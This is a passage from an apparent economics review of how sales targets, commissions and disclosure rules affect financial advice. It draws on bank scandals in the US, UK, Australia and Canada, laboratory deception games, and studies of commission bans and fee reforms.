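The first settlement, in September 2016, cost Wells Fargo $185 million. The board then took back or withheld more than $180 million from senior leaders, including about $69 million from Stumpf and $66 million from Tolstedt. In February 2018, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing. By November 2019, the bank had refunded at least $42.9 million to customers, compared with the $2.6 million in fees it had first reported. In 2020, it paid $3 billion to settle federal criminal and civil investigations.

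The OCC pursued 11 executives individually. In January 2025, it fined the last three a total of $18.5 million, including $10 million for the branch network's risk officer and $7 million for the chief auditor, according to MLex's *US OCC fines three ex-Wells Fargo execs $18.5 million* (2025). The OCC (2020) had originally sought $5 million from the risk officer and $2 million from the auditor. The OCC reported that the other eight paid about $43 million in total.

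In its 2020 charges, the OCC said that hundreds of thousands of employees had taken part in misconduct, which it defined broadly enough to include delaying an account until the next sales period. But in its 2025 announcement, it referred to thousands. The OCC had supervised the bank throughout, so it too had a reason to blame executives who hid information.

The Federal Reserve lifted its limit on Wells Fargo's growth in June 2025. In September 2026, the executive hired to help fix the bank's regulatory problems was about to become its chief risk officer, as Wack reported in *Latest leadership shuffle shows Wells Fargo is in new phase* (2026). The bank has defeated a lawsuit by Tim Sloan, Stumpf's successor, over about $34 million in withheld pay, according to Law360's *Wells Fargo Beats Ex-CEO's $34M Back-Pay Lawsuit*.

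### Britain: large bonuses and sudden jumps in pay

Payment protection insurance (PPI) covers a borrower's loan repayments if they fall ill or lose their job. British banks sold it alongside loans, often to people who could never have claimed on it or did not know they had bought it. They and other lenders have since paid about £38 billion in compensation.

Some British firms paid large bonuses, unlike Wells Fargo. *Risks to customers from financial incentives* (2013), by the Financial Services Authority, then the British regulator, describes a firm whose staff could earn up to 100% of their basic salary for selling loans and payment protection insurance (PPI). They got no bonus unless at least half of their customers took the insurance. Someone who had sold 49 policies to 100 customers could therefore gain an entire bonus by selling one more policy to that group. At the bank Alliance & Leicester,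 advisers earned much more for selling PPI than for selling the loan it covered.

In 2010 and 2011 the FSA reviewed 22 banks, insurers and investment firms, and published its findings in 2012. Twenty had pay features that made mis-selling more likely, and 11 of those were not managing the risk properly. One firm multiplied an employee's bonus for the whole month by up to eight once they had sold a certain number of products. Another paid up to £10,000 each to the first 21 people to reach a target.

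A third firm adjusted basic salaries every quarter according to sales, and the top band earned more than three times as much as the lower one. The FSA looked at advisers who were close to dropping a band and found that several had made many sales at the end of the quarter, some to relatives and not always by the proper procedure. One had rushed through six sales in the last few days. This is direct evidence for the prediction about thresholds, though from only a few people at one firm.

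The FSA warned firms to check what happened to customers, not just whether they were satisfied. One firm phoned customers after a sale to ask whether the salesperson had explained the product's main features, but a customer who had heard a misleading explanation could sincerely answer yes.

Many respondents to the draft guidance brought up targets and performance management, according to an FSA press release. The final version told firms not to let the risks move from the bonus scheme into these areas.

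### Australia: charging for nothing

The Australian Royal Commission of 2018–19, led by the former judge Kenneth Hayne, also linked misconduct to pay based on sales. But some of its best-known cases involved no new sale. Large banks and the wealth manager AMP charged customers for ongoing advice they never received, and kept charging some of them after their deaths.

This required no quota. Like a trail fee, the charge continued until the customer noticed and cancelled it. Hayne recommended that firms review front-line staff's pay at least once a year and consider how employees do their work as well as what they achieve.

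### Canada: pressure without much bonus

The Canadian broadcaster CBC investigated bank sales practices in 2017, and a federal review in 2018 found that branches operated like stores, according to a timeline in iask.ca's *Big banks' sales targets may influence mutual fund advisers' product recommendations*. After another CBC investigation in 2024, two regulators, the OSC and CIRO, surveyed 2,863 people who sold mutual funds in the Ontario branches of the country's five largest banks. They published the results in July 2025 as *Sales Culture Concerns at Five of Canada's Bank-Affiliated Dealers*.

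Bonuses and profit-sharing made up only 10% of the average seller's pay, but 68% felt pressure to sell at least sometimes, and 44% agreed that people feared losing their jobs over missed targets. A quarter said that clients had at least sometimes received recommendations that were not in their interests, and those who felt more pressure were more likely to report this. This supports the view that the threat of job loss can lead to poor recommendations even without a large bonus, although unhappy employees may simply be more critical of everything.

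Most of the sellers had scorecards that compared them with their colleagues, and 40% said that scorecards influenced what they recommended, while 37% disagreed. One seller explained that most sellers earn nothing directly from selling a mutual fund, but that a fund counts for much more on the scorecard than a guaranteed savings certificate, and the scorecard affects bonuses and promotions.

The survey was voluntary and measured employees' beliefs about the advice, not the advice itself. The banks replied that they put customers' interests first, Bickis (2025) reported for the Canadian Press. The regulators have since begun compliance examinations of all five dealers, according to Investment Executive.

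### What the pay systems had in common

| Feature | Wells Fargo | British firms | Canadian banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A target that changes the reward | Quarterly bonus of $250, $500 or $800 | Bonus for the whole month multiplied by up to eight | Targets on scorecards, which can affect pay |
| A penalty for missing it | Poor ratings, public shaming, sometimes dismissal | Lower basic salary at one firm | 44% say people fear losing their jobs |
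| Comparison with colleagues | Daily and monthly rankings | Prizes for the first 21 to reach a target | Scorecards comparing employees |
| Extra credit for certain products | Credit for second checking accounts | More for PPI than for the loan | More points for funds than for savings certificates |
| Managers paid for their staff's sales | Yes | At some firms | Not covered by the survey |

In each country, employees had a target, and whether they met it could change their pay or prospects. The size of the bonus was not a common factor, since it ranged from 3% of a Wells Fargo teller's salary to 100% of a British salesperson's.

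### Quota banks without a scandal

Regulators and boards seldom commission a long report on a bank where nothing went wrong. The Wells Fargo report would read the same even if most banks with sales quotas treated their customers well. It can explain how quotas led to fraud there, but not how likely they are to lead to fraud elsewhere.

The FSA's review is less affected by this problem because it covered a mixture of firms. It found risky pay at 20 of the 22, which suggests that such pay is normal in the industry and that a scandal also requires something else, such as weak checks or unreachable goals. But the FSA did not measure how much each firm mis-sold, and mis-selling at firms without a scandal may simply have gone unnoticed.

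Comparing branches within Wells Fargo also helps, because it rules out differences between banks. Misconduct was worst where managers pushed hardest, as in Los Angeles and Arizona, and it grew as the goals got harder. These comparisons are not experiments, since the managers and markets differed too.

The 2004 memo by Wells Fargo's own investigators said that two competitors had revised their sales incentives and afterwards dismissed far fewer people for cheating. The directors give no names or figures for these banks, and fewer dismissals could also mean that the banks had stopped looking for cheating. The investigators recommended that Wells Fargo consider reducing or abolishing its sales goals and stop threatening people who missed them, 12 years before it did so.

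## Experiments that change advisers' pay or reveal it

An experimenter can change one feature of an adviser's pay and keep the rest the same, which investigators of a bank scandal can't do. Most such experiments use students and small sums of money, but a few took place in real workplaces.

### The deception game

Economists often study dishonest advice with the deception game, which Uri Gneezy introduced in 2005. An adviser knows what each of several options would pay. The client doesn't, and has to choose based on the adviser's message. The option that pays the adviser most is not the best one for the client.

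Angelova and Regner (2018), in *Can a Bonus Overcome Moral Hazard?*, used a version with four options.

| Option | Adviser earns | Client earns |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 tokens | 5 tokens |
| B | 5 tokens | 10 tokens |
| C | 5 tokens | 2 tokens |
| D | 5 tokens | 2 tokens |

The letters changed places from round to round, so clients knew the four pairs of payoffs but not which letter stood for which pair. The adviser sent one of four fixed messages, such as "With option A you will earn the most." The client could follow the recommendation or refuse it, in which case the computer picked one of the other three options at random.

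Options C and D are there to reduce the payoff from telling the truth in the hope of being disbelieved. With only A and B, an adviser who expected the client to disbelieve the message could truthfully recommend B and collect 10 tokens when the client chose A. With four options, the same strategy earns 6.7 tokens on average.

The extra 5 tokens an adviser earns from option A work like a commission. An adviser who cared only about money and expected the client to follow the advice would never recommend B. In the basic version of the game, advisers still recommended B 27% of the time.

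### A bonus after the client has seen the result

Angelova and Regner then added a reward that depended on the client's approval. In half of the versions, clients learned how good the advice had been and could then pay the adviser a voluntary bonus. The researchers also varied whether clients could recognize an adviser they had dealt with before, and whether they could choose among five advisers or were assigned one. In all, 480 students at the University of Jena played 15 rounds each, with 30 advisers in each version.

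| | Truthful advice without a bonus | Truthful advice with a possible bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned adviser, not recognizable | 27% | 33% |
| Assigned adviser, recognizable | 32% | 56% |
| Chosen adviser, not recognizable | 44% | 62% |
| Chosen adviser, recognizable | 74% | 75% |

When clients were assigned an adviser, neither the bonus nor recognition alone had a statistically significant effect, but together they doubled the rate of truthful advice. When clients could choose their adviser, the bonus and recognition each helped. Adding the bonus to recognition made no further difference, perhaps because there was little room left for improvement.

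The bonus was too small to make honesty profitable within a single round. In the version with only a bonus, 81% of clients who had followed truthful advice paid one, and the average bonus was 1.34 tokens. An adviser who told the truth could expect about 1.1 tokens for giving up 5. The researchers attribute the improvement to reciprocity, the wish to return a kindness, and conclude that reciprocity needs several opportunities to work. Advisers whom clients could recognize knew they would meet each client about three times, and advisers whom clients could choose might serve several clients at once.

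Choice and recognition together also gave advisers a financial reason to be honest. A few advisers attracted most of the clients early on by charging low fees, and kept them by telling the truth. As a result, average earnings across all advisers fell from 7.71 tokens a round in the basic version to 5.68 in the version with choice, recognition and a bonus, while clients' average earnings rose from 5.81 to 9.17.

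The average bonus dropped sharply in the last round, to zero in the version with only a bonus, so gratitude alone does not explain the bonuses either. Advisers whom clients could choose also became much less truthful in that round. Both sides seem to have behaved well partly because they expected to keep dealing with each other.

This is the closest test with human advisers of a reward for approval, and Angelova and Regner compare the bonus to a review on an online feedback site. But two features of the game favored honesty. Clients knew exactly how good the advice had been before they decided on the bonus, and advisers could send only a fixed sentence, so they could not earn a bonus by being charming or agreeing with the client. Outside the laboratory, an adviser can often please a client without giving up a commission.

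Earlier experiments give some idea of what happens when clients know less. In a trust game by Huck, Lünser and Tyran (2012), buyers learned the quality of what they had bought. Sellers behaved honestly 28% of the time in the basic version, and 92% of the time when buyers could choose a seller and knew the sellers' past behavior. Choice and reputation did not help in the credence-goods experiment by Dulleck and colleagues, where sellers provided adequate quality 47% of the time without them and 36% with them. Angelova and Regner think this is most likely because buyers in the credence-goods experiment could not fully detect cheating. Their explanation is plausible but not certain. Those buyers did learn whether the quality had been sufficient, though not whether they had bought more than they needed, and the games also differed in other ways.

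### A fee before the advice

In *Do voluntary payments to advisors improve the quality of financial advice?*, Angelova and Regner (2013) compared an upfront payment, which clients made before knowing what the advice would be, with a bonus afterwards and a combination of the two. Advisers were most truthful under the combination, where each side could return the other's kindness, and the researchers identify the bonus as the key feature. The bonus had less effect on its own, and that effect faded over the rounds.

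Angelova (2016), in *What renders financial advisors less treacherous?*, tested up-front payments in a one-round game, so neither reputation nor a later bonus could affect the advice. Each adviser made two recommendations, one in case the client paid and one in case the client did not. An obligatory payment of €2 raised the rate of truthful advice from 19% to 34%, but with 32 advisers the increase was only weakly significant. A voluntary payment of €1 produced the least truthful advice of the four kinds of payment she tried. She suspects advisers resented giving up €5 of their own for what they considered "peanuts".

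Payment was more closely related to clients' trust than to advisers' honesty. Of the 63 clients who could choose whether to pay, all 15 who paid followed the advice, compared with only ten of the 48 who did not. The clients who chose to pay €1 expected 71% of paid advisers to tell the truth, about twice the share that did so even in the versions with more honest advisers.

*Soft Regulation for Financial Advisors* (Veittinger, Lohse and Qari, 2025) found a similar pattern in a more realistic game with 276 participants in Berlin. In each round, the adviser privately learned whether a project was good or bad and decided whether to recommend it. If the client invested in it, the adviser earned a commission of 3,500 points on top of a salary of 2,000. Good projects usually succeeded and bad ones usually failed, but a client who lost money could not be sure the adviser had been dishonest. The researchers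 counted any recommendation of a bad project as misconduct.

In one version, the client had to pay the adviser 200 points before hearing a recommendation. The researchers hoped that advisers would respond to this sign of trust with honest advice, but advisers recommended 49% of bad projects, compared with 44% in the basic version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Clients who paid followed 92% of recommendations, compared with 57% in the basic version. When the recommended project was bad, 90% of the paying clients invested, compared with 52% in the basic version.

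The fee may not have caused this extra trust. A client who did not intend to invest had no reason to pay, so the clients who paid were probably already the most trusting. Clients paid in only about half of the rounds, which limited the damage from bad advice but also made them miss good advice. They invested in 20% of bad projects, compared with 23% in the basic version, and in 48% of good ones, compared with 60%. The advisers whom clients rarely paid in the first half of the game increased their misconduct most in the second half, which suggests that they resented not being paid or were trying to make up for lost income.

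Clients also prefer to pay later. In *Out-of-Pocket vs. Out-of-Investment in Financial Advisory Fees*, Mugerman, Sade and Winter offered people a virtual adviser who would raise their chance of winning the better of two assets from 40% to 90%. People who had to pay before learning the result were willing to pay 22% less than people who paid afterwards, although the fee did not depend on the result in either case. If regulators replace commissions with up-front fees, some people may therefore stop buying advice. The virtual adviser always delivered the promised improvement, so the experiment did not test advisers' honesty.

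Late payment gives advisers a better reason to be honest only if clients learn something useful in the meantime. In the deception game they learn the answer within minutes, but someone saving for retirement may wait decades. The chatbots of Liang and colleagues, described earlier, also differed in this timing. Simulated customers rated one before learning how the purchase had turned out and the other afterwards.

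### Building up a reputation and then using it

Veittinger and colleagues also tested a measure of honesty that advisers could show to clients. For 100 points, an adviser could reveal a "truthfulness rate", the share of earlier rounds in which the adviser had recommended a project that succeeded or held back one that failed. An adviser who in ten rounds had recommended five successful projects and held back two failures would have a rate of 70%. The rate was somewhat informative but imperfect, since good projects sometimes failed. When advisers showed it, 68% of the projects they recommended were good, compared with 57% when they hid it.

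The rate did not reduce misconduct overall. Advisers recommended 48% of bad projects, slightly more than in the basic version. Those with above-average rates recommended about 35% of their bad projects during the first 12 rounds and 61% during the last six. Between the middle and final thirds of the game, misconduct rose by 28 percentage points in the version with ratings and by 7 to 9 points in the other versions. The researchers conclude that some advisers earned a good rating to exploit it later.

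They suggest giving recent behavior more weight in the rating. This would shorten the time an adviser could benefit from an old reputation, but it would not restrain someone about to leave the business. When clients could recognize and choose their advisers, those in Jena had stayed mostly honest until the last few rounds. In Berlin, the computer assigned advisers at random, so a cheated client could turn down the next recommendation but not switch to a better adviser. The Berlin clients also had to judge honesty from results that depended partly on luck.

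In a sender-receiver game in *Evasive Lying in Strategic Communication* (Khalmetski, Rockenbach and Werner, 2017), penalties for lying made people more truthful, but not once they could pretend not to know the truth. Financial advisers can easily do this, because nobody knows which investment will do best. If an adviser told a client that two bonds were hard to compare, a regulator couldn't prove the statement false.

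### Paying loan officers for volume

The best workplace evidence comes from one of the largest American banks, which had long paid its small-business loan officers a fixed salary to judge applications. In January 2005, the bank changed the pay of about half of its New England officers to encourage them to look for new customers. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) compared the two groups in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, using more than 30,000 applications handled by over 130 officers in the two years around the change.

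The officers in the new program received 80% of their old salary plus a bonus. Half of the bonus depended on the total value of the loans they made, a quarter on the number of loans, and a quarter on how quickly they made decisions. They made 31% more loans, the average loan was 15% larger, and the default rate rose by 24%. If officers under the old plan had made 100 loans and four had defaulted, the same officers under the new plan would have made 131 loans, of which six or seven would have defaulted.

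The bank wanted new customers, but the researchers found no increase in the number or quality of applications, so the officers must have approved applications they would previously have turned down. The approved loans looked as sound on paper as before. But officers also interview applicants, and may form doubts about a business that do not appear in its accounts. The researchers conclude that officers on the bonus plan ignored more of these doubts. They inferred this from the extra defaults, because the bank's data did not record most of what officers learned in person.

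Paying for the volume of loans drew effort away from judging them, which is harder to measure, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts. The bank had anticipated the problem and denied the bonus to officers if later reviews found fault with more than 5% of their approvals. But a reviewer who relied on the paperwork would have had trouble spotting loans that were bad only for reasons not in the file.

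The bank moved all the officers whose personnel records were in one of two computer systems left over from a merger. Officers could not switch systems, and the two groups had handled similar applications and made similar loans the year before, so this was probably nearly as good as random assignment. In an experiment at an Indian bank, Cole, Kanz and Klapper themselves set the pay of loan officers who assessed actual loan applications. Officers rewarded for volume approved more applications, and the quality of the approved loans fell.

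Loan officers' decisions also show how pay for volume can lead to bad decisions without any pressure on the customer. The applicants had asked for the loans and were presumably pleased to get them, so the officers only had to reject fewer applications.

### Bonuses that reward good timing

The theory also predicts that distortions will cluster around deadlines and thresholds. The American bank shows a sign of this. *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (2014), an early version of the study, found that loans made at the end of the month were more likely to perform badly.

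*The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014) studied a leading software company that paid its salespeople an accelerating commission, with a rate that rose as they sold more. For example, the rate might be 5% on the first $1 million of sales in a quarter and 15% on anything above that. A salesperson who has already sold $1 million would earn $75,000 on a $500,000 deal that closes this quarter, but perhaps only $25,000 if it closes next quarter, when the count starts again from zero. The salesperson would still gain by offering the customer a 20% discount to sign now, because 15% of $400,000 is $60,000. The company, however, would lose $100,000 in revenue and pay a larger commission.

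Larkin found that the company's salespeople did this regularly. They accepted much lower prices in quarters when closing a deal would benefit them, which cost the company 6 to 8% of its revenue. This is evidence that salespeople exploit thresholds, but it doesn't show that thresholds always hurt customers, since these customers got a discount. Corporate software buyers know they can wait for a better price, but a bank customer may not know that a second account is unnecessary. A salesperson close to a target can exploit that instead of lowering the price.

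Setting targets more often changes what employees sell. *The Effects of Quota Frequency on Sales Force Performance* reports a field experiment in which daily quotas stopped weaker salespeople from giving up towards the end of a month. But salespeople sold more cheap items and fewer valuable, higher-margin ones. Customers also returned less merchandise, so daily quotas do not necessarily lead to the kind of abuse seen at Wells Fargo, where branches that missed a daily quota also had to make up the shortfall the next day.

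Some employers reward teams instead of individuals. Danilov, Biemann, Kring and Sliwka (2013) tested this with financial professionals in *The Dark Side of Team Incentives* and found that team pay can make advice worse. One possible reason is that an adviser who turns down a bad sale also costs colleagues money, so loyalty to the team becomes a reason to mislead the client.

### Telling clients about the conflict

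Disclosure leaves the adviser's pay unchanged and relies on clients to take it into account. In the best-known experiment, by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), people guessed the value of the coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance. An adviser who had examined the jar more closely suggested a figure. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. The researchers told only some of the guessers about the reward for high guesses.

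The advisers with a conflict of interest suggested higher figures when the guessers knew about the conflict. The guessers discounted the suggestions, but by less than the advisers had raised them. For example, if disclosure leads an adviser to add another $4 and the guesser to subtract another $2, the guess ends up $2 higher than without disclosure. In this experiment, disclosure therefore hurt the guessers, whom it should have protected, and helped the advisers.

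Angelova summarizes the two explanations. The first is that clients find it hard to correct for a bias by the right amount, or even in the right direction. The second is that advisers feel freer to exaggerate once they have warned the client, and also exaggerate because they expect the client to discount their advice. The experiment supports a doubt Inderst and Ottaviani raised about their own case for disclosure, that a warning may not make trusting customers wary enough.

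Clients can also distrust advice and follow it anyway. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) had people choose between two lotteries after an adviser recommended the worse one. When the adviser revealed that he would gain if they chose that lottery, people trusted the recommendation less but felt more pressure to accept it. Refusing now meant openly denying the adviser a reward or suggesting that he was dishonest. People felt less pressure when someone else disclosed the adviser's interest, when they could decide in private, or when they could change their minds later. This suggests that a third party should make the disclosure and that clients should have time to decide after the adviser has gone.

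Disclosure can mislead clients even when the adviser's behavior doesn't change. Economists at the US Federal Trade Commission tested a proposed rule that would have made mortgage brokers reveal their compensation. In an experiment published in 2004, they showed loan descriptions to more than 500 recent mortgage customers, and the disclosure led many of them to choose a more expensive loan. Suppose a broker's loan costs $4,000 in total, including $1,500 for the broker, and a bank's own loan costs $4,300. The broker's loan is cheaper, but only the broker has to disclose a payment, so a customer may choose the bank's loan to avoid the $1,500 instead of comparing the total costs.

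Other experiments are more encouraging. In one by Kartal and Tremewan, an adviser who knew the best policy could accept a side payment in return for recommending a particular policy, whether or not it was the best. Decisions clearly improved when the researchers always told the decision-maker whether the adviser had taken the payment, but much less reliably when the adviser could choose whether to reveal it. The benefits also declined over time. In a deception game, Ismayilov and Potters (2013) found that disclosing advisers' payoffs neither helped nor hurt.

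These results may differ because some disclosures were easier for clients to act on. A client who knows that a payment has forced the adviser to recommend a particular policy can ignore the recommendation. A client who knows only that the adviser wants a high guess has to work out how much to subtract from the adviser's estimate, and the adviser can respond by raising the estimate further. Fund buyers are usually in the second position. If so, telling a client "your adviser earns $309 on this bond and $215 on an otherwise identical one that pays you more interest" would be far more useful than saying that advisers may receive commissions. None of the experiments described here tested such a message, though India's disclosure rule for insurance agents let researchers study disclosure in a real market.

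### Small stakes, students and known answers

Participants in these games had little money at stake. The Jena students earned an average of €19 for up to two hours, and only two of their 15 rounds counted towards their pay. A broker who could sell the worse bond to many clients a year would give up far more by being honest, so people may be less honest at work than in the laboratory. But a broker can also lose a job or license for dishonesty, and usually has to face the client. It is not obvious which of these differences matters more.

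Employees in the workplace studies had real salaries at stake and, like the players in the games, responded to what the pay rewarded. These studies provide much less evidence about voluntary approval, since no bank or software company in them let customers decide what an employee earned. That evidence comes almost entirely from experiments on students, with only about 30 to 50 advisers in each version. The Jena experiment also required advisers to give all their clients the same recommendation, so it could not show whether advisers would be honest with attentive clients and cheat trusting ones.

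Advisers in the deception game also know which option is best for the client. They know that recommending another would mislead someone, and some refuse to do it even when it means earning less. The Canadian advisers who bought expensive funds for their own portfolios, by contrast, believed in their advice, so a bonus that appeals to an adviser's conscience would do little to change that advice. These experiments are also too short to show who would leave the profession under a different pay plan and who would replace them.

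## What happened when the rules on advice changed

Unlike a laboratory game, a new law applies to a whole profession at once. Advisers can leave, companies can redesign their products, and some clients can end up with no adviser. Governments have made advisers disclose their commissions, restricted or banned those commissions, imposed a legal duty towards the client, and changed who supervises advisers. Researchers then compare advice, purchases or complaints before and after the change, ideally alongside a group it did not affect.

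### India: disclosing the commission on one product

On July 1, 2010, India's insurance regulator began requiring agents to disclose their commissions on unit-linked insurance plans. These work much like whole life insurance, except that the insurer invests the savings in shares. The rule did not cover whole life insurance, which also paid high commissions.

Anagol and colleagues sent undercover shoppers to agents shortly before and shortly after that date. Every shopper began by asking about unit-linked plans. Agents recommended them in 80 to 90% of visits before July and in 40 to 65% afterwards. The drop was immediate, so a gradual loss of interest in the plans is unlikely to explain it. After adjusting for the type of insurer, the shopper and the meeting place, the researchers estimated a fall of 19 percentage points. Recommendations of whole life insurance rose by 17 points, offsetting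 nearly all of that fall. Agents were no more likely than before to recommend term insurance, the product that suits most people best, and the premiums they proposed were similar to those before the change.

Agents had been required to disclose a plan's total charges since earlier that year. If a plan had 10,000 rupees in charges and 6,000 of that went to the agent, the client could see the 10,000 before July but the 6,000 only afterwards. The agents were therefore avoiding disclosure of their commissions rather than of the total charges. A random half of the shoppers asked about commissions, and this made no detectable difference, so agents seem to have moved away from the disclosed product without waiting for a client to object.

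The visits after July included more agents of the state-owned Life Insurance Corporation, which could distort the comparison. But among agents of state-owned insurers alone, recommendations of unit-linked plans fell by about 30 points. Among agents of private insurers, the fall could have been due to chance. In the main experiment, agents of state-owned insurers were 12 points less likely than others to include term insurance in their advice, so state ownership did not make them more scrupulous.

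In Inderst and Ottaviani's model, companies respond to disclosure by lowering the commission. The Indian agents instead switched to a product whose commission they could still hide, which supports the prediction that abuse moves to whatever is not disclosed. Anagol and colleagues conclude that disclosure rules should cover all products that can replace one another. Their study cannot show whether such a rule would have improved the advice or whether agents would have found another way to be paid.

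### Banning commissions

Britain, the Netherlands and Australia went further and banned sales commissions on many financial products. The British ban took effect at the end of 2012, together with higher qualification requirements for advisers. The number of advisers fell from about 40,000 in 2011 to about 31,000 by January 2014, according to figures that Reuter and Schoar cite. Yet early studies for the British regulator found that only slightly fewer households were getting advice and that its price had risen only a little.

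More than three-quarters of British advisers stayed after the ban on commission, presumably because they could charge clients directly. In the mis-selling model, they should all have left, because an adviser who earns nothing extra from a sale has no reason to look for customers. Some of the 9,000 who did leave may have wanted to avoid the new exams, so it is hard to tell how many left because of the ban.

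Such a reform helps overall only if the benefit of better advice to households that keep an adviser outweighs the harm to those left without one. Canada offers some evidence about the second group. In 2001, five of its ten provinces imposed stricter requirements on advisers who sold mutual funds. Linnainmaa, Foerster and others estimate that this reduced the share of households with an adviser by 3 percentage points, from 35%, and the share that owned any mutual funds by 2.3 points. Households that kept their advisers took as much investment risk as before, so the people who stopped investing in funds had probably lost an adviser.

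A rough calculation shows how much these few households can matter. The client in the earlier example, who would leave $10,000 in cash without an adviser, lost $300 a year by going without advice. If households with an adviser save $26 a year on the same sum after a reform, then with the Canadian proportions, 32 households gain a total of $832 and three households without an adviser lose $900. The example leaves out investment risk, and the Canadian rules were not a commission ban. But a reform can evidently improve advice for nearly everyone who still receives it without making households better off on average.

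The $26 comes from the most encouraging study of a ban. British online platforms sell funds to people who choose their own investments, and many publish "best-buy" lists. Cookson and colleagues found that these lists favored funds managed by the platform's own company and funds that shared more of their revenue with the platform. Investors gave less weight to recommendations of the platform's own funds, but they did not discount recommendations influenced by revenue sharing, which they could not see. After Britain banned revenue sharing in 2014, the platforms' recommendations improved and investors' fees fell by at least 0.26 percentage points, compared with an average fee of 1.58% over the whole period.

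These investors corrected for a conflict they could see, which is some evidence that disclosure can work outside the laboratory. But a best-buy list is the same for everyone, so the study does not cover personal advice, where an adviser can learn what a client believes and build on it.

### What replaced the banned payments

In Switzerland, a court stopped some banks from keeping the payments they received from fund companies. Schaub and Straumann found that these banks then favored their own funds and structured products, which include bonds like JPMorgan's. Clients' returns after fees fell, especially among those who knew little about finance. The ban removed the banks' income from other companies' funds but not from their own, which gave them a new reason to recommend their own.

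The British platforms could also have promoted their own funds more heavily. Perhaps they had less to gain from this because their customers already discounted such recommendations. Bank clients who rely on an adviser may be less suspicious.

Companies may also respond to a ban on one kind of payment by paying in another way. In August 2009, India banned entry fees on mutual funds, which the funds had mainly used to pay brokers. If brokers had been recommending funds for their high entry fees, those funds should have lost sales to the others. Reuter and Schoar report that they did not. They add that the researchers who studied the ban suspect fund companies of substituting other commissions. But sales would have followed the same pattern if entry fees had never much influenced brokers, so this is weak evidence that companies evaded the ban.

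Israel reduced commissions instead of banning them. In 2013, it cut the commission that banks received for selling share funds by more than the commission for other funds. All the banks sold virtually all the funds and received the same commission for any fund of a given type. Since 2007, they had also been forbidden to tie their advisers' pay to sales. Sokolinski found that fund companies passed the entire saving on to investors through lower fees, launched more share funds, and attracted more money to them.

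Money flowed into the funds that now paid less commission, probably because they had become cheaper and the advisers, who didn't earn the commission themselves, lost nothing by recommending them. The same cut might have worked much worse in a country where advisers live on commission, because money might have left those funds.

### Australia: clients who do not reply

Australia's 2013 Future of Financial Advice reforms banned commissions on financial products and required advisers to send clients a yearly statement of fees. Clients also had to confirm every two years that they wanted to keep receiving advice. This requirement protects people who would otherwise keep paying without noticing, as customers of the large Australian banks did when they were charged for advice they never received.

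Edelen, Fong and Han examined who stopped receiving advice. More sophisticated investors tended to leave once they saw the fees clearly, and probably expected to manage well on their own. Less sophisticated investors were much more likely to lose their adviser because they did not answer the renewal request. On average, clients with advisers had earned higher returns than people who invested alone, so some who did not reply may have lost useful advice.

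Silence therefore does not show whether a client wants advice. Under a trail fee it counts as continued consent, while under the Australian rule it counts as refusal. Both assumptions are often wrong, and both affect inattentive clients most. Regulators could avoid some of the damage by deciding what happens to clients after they lose an adviser. At the Oregon universities, for example, a suitable default fund replaced the brokers.

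### Spain: making the payments more equal

The European Union's 2018 investment rules, known as MiFID II, led one Spanish investment firm to change how it paid its advisers. Each fund charged clients a yearly management fee, and the adviser received a share of it, called a trail fee. Before 2018, the share varied by fund and adviser. The firm then set the same share for everyone.

Equalising the share of management fees paid to advisers narrowed the differences in their pay but did not remove them, because the funds still charged different fees. Suppose one fund charges 1.5% a year and gives the adviser 40% of that, while another charges 1% and gives the adviser 20%. On an investment of €100,000, the adviser earns €600 a year from the first fund and €200 from the second. If the share becomes 30% for both, the adviser earns €450 and €300, so the gap falls from €400 to €150.

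Battiston and colleagues followed individual clients, funds and advisers from 2015 to 2020. When an adviser's payment from a fund rose by 10%, existing clients' investments in that fund rose by 4.9%. The response was about three times as large among new clients. It was also stronger among clients who said they knew less about finance and among those who had more reason to trust their adviser, for instance because they lived nearby. Clients of advisers whose pay did not change showed no such shift.

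Most of the adjustment came from new money, which advisers steered towards the funds that now paid them more. They did not get clients to move existing savings between funds. One likely reason is that an adviser who reverses earlier advice has to explain why. Leaving existing savings in place would limit how quickly a reform can help existing clients, since money that advisers put into the wrong fund because of an old commission may stay there.

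The results are also evidence against the idea that continuing payments make advisers careful. These advisers had long relationships with their clients and lost income if a client left, but their advice still favoured the products that paid them more.

To estimate the harm, the researchers built a model in which each client wants high returns and low risk, and the adviser makes the funds that pay the adviser most seem better than they are. This distortion reduced the average client's utility, a measure of how well the portfolio's risk and return suit them, by 6 to 9%. The reform reduced that loss by between a fifth and a half. The size of the loss depends on the model's assumptions, but the change in what clients bought was observed directly. That change is the best evidence from the field that making an adviser's pay more equal across funds improves advice, though it comes from only one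 firm.

### Germany: trusting the same advice more

In September 2009, a German online bank let clients replace the usual charges on mutual funds with a yearly "flat fee" of 0.7 to 1% of their portfolio. In return, the bank stopped charging them front loads, which averaged 2%, and passed on any payments it received from fund companies. A client with €50,000 would pay €500 a year, the same as the front load on €25,000 of new fund purchases, so the scheme suited people who bought funds often.

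*Switching from commissions on mutual funds to flat-fees* (Meyer, Uhr and colleagues, 2023) compared 699 clients who switched with similar clients who did not. Both before and after the switch, advisers earned a fixed salary and a bonus of no more than a month's pay, which depended on the results of the bank and the division. The bank assigned an adviser at random for each phone call. Advisers recommended similar products to clients who paid commissions and clients who paid flat fees, and their advice did not change when a client switched.

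But the clients who switched asked for advice more often and were at least 38% more likely to follow it. Their portfolios grew by an average of €30,774 relative to the other group's and became better diversified. Over three years, their risk-adjusted returns before fees improved by 3.5 percentage points a year. The 45 clients in the scheme who took part in a survey considered its advice fairer and better than advice paid for by commissions.

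A gain of 3.5 points is very large for a scheme that did not change the advice. The clients chose to switch, and even before switching they were wealthier and had better portfolios than the rest. Meyer and colleagues matched them with clients who had behaved similarly, but matching cannot account for plans people have not yet acted on. Someone about to take investing more seriously would have had good reason to sign up. Clients who switched after a marketing campaign behaved much like those who switched at other times, which makes it less likely that such plans explain the gain but does not rule it out.

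The researchers say their results are not a case for banning commissions, because they do not know how clients who preferred commissions would have reacted. But the study suggests that people trust identical advice more when they think the adviser has no reason to mislead them. The extra trust helped at this bank, where the advice was reasonably good, but it could have cost clients money if the advice had been bad.

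### A duty to act in the client's interest

A government can extend the fiduciary duty to more advisers instead of changing how they are paid. In the United States, registered investment advisers have long had this duty, but brokers traditionally only had to recommend a suitable product, and could choose whichever one paid them most.

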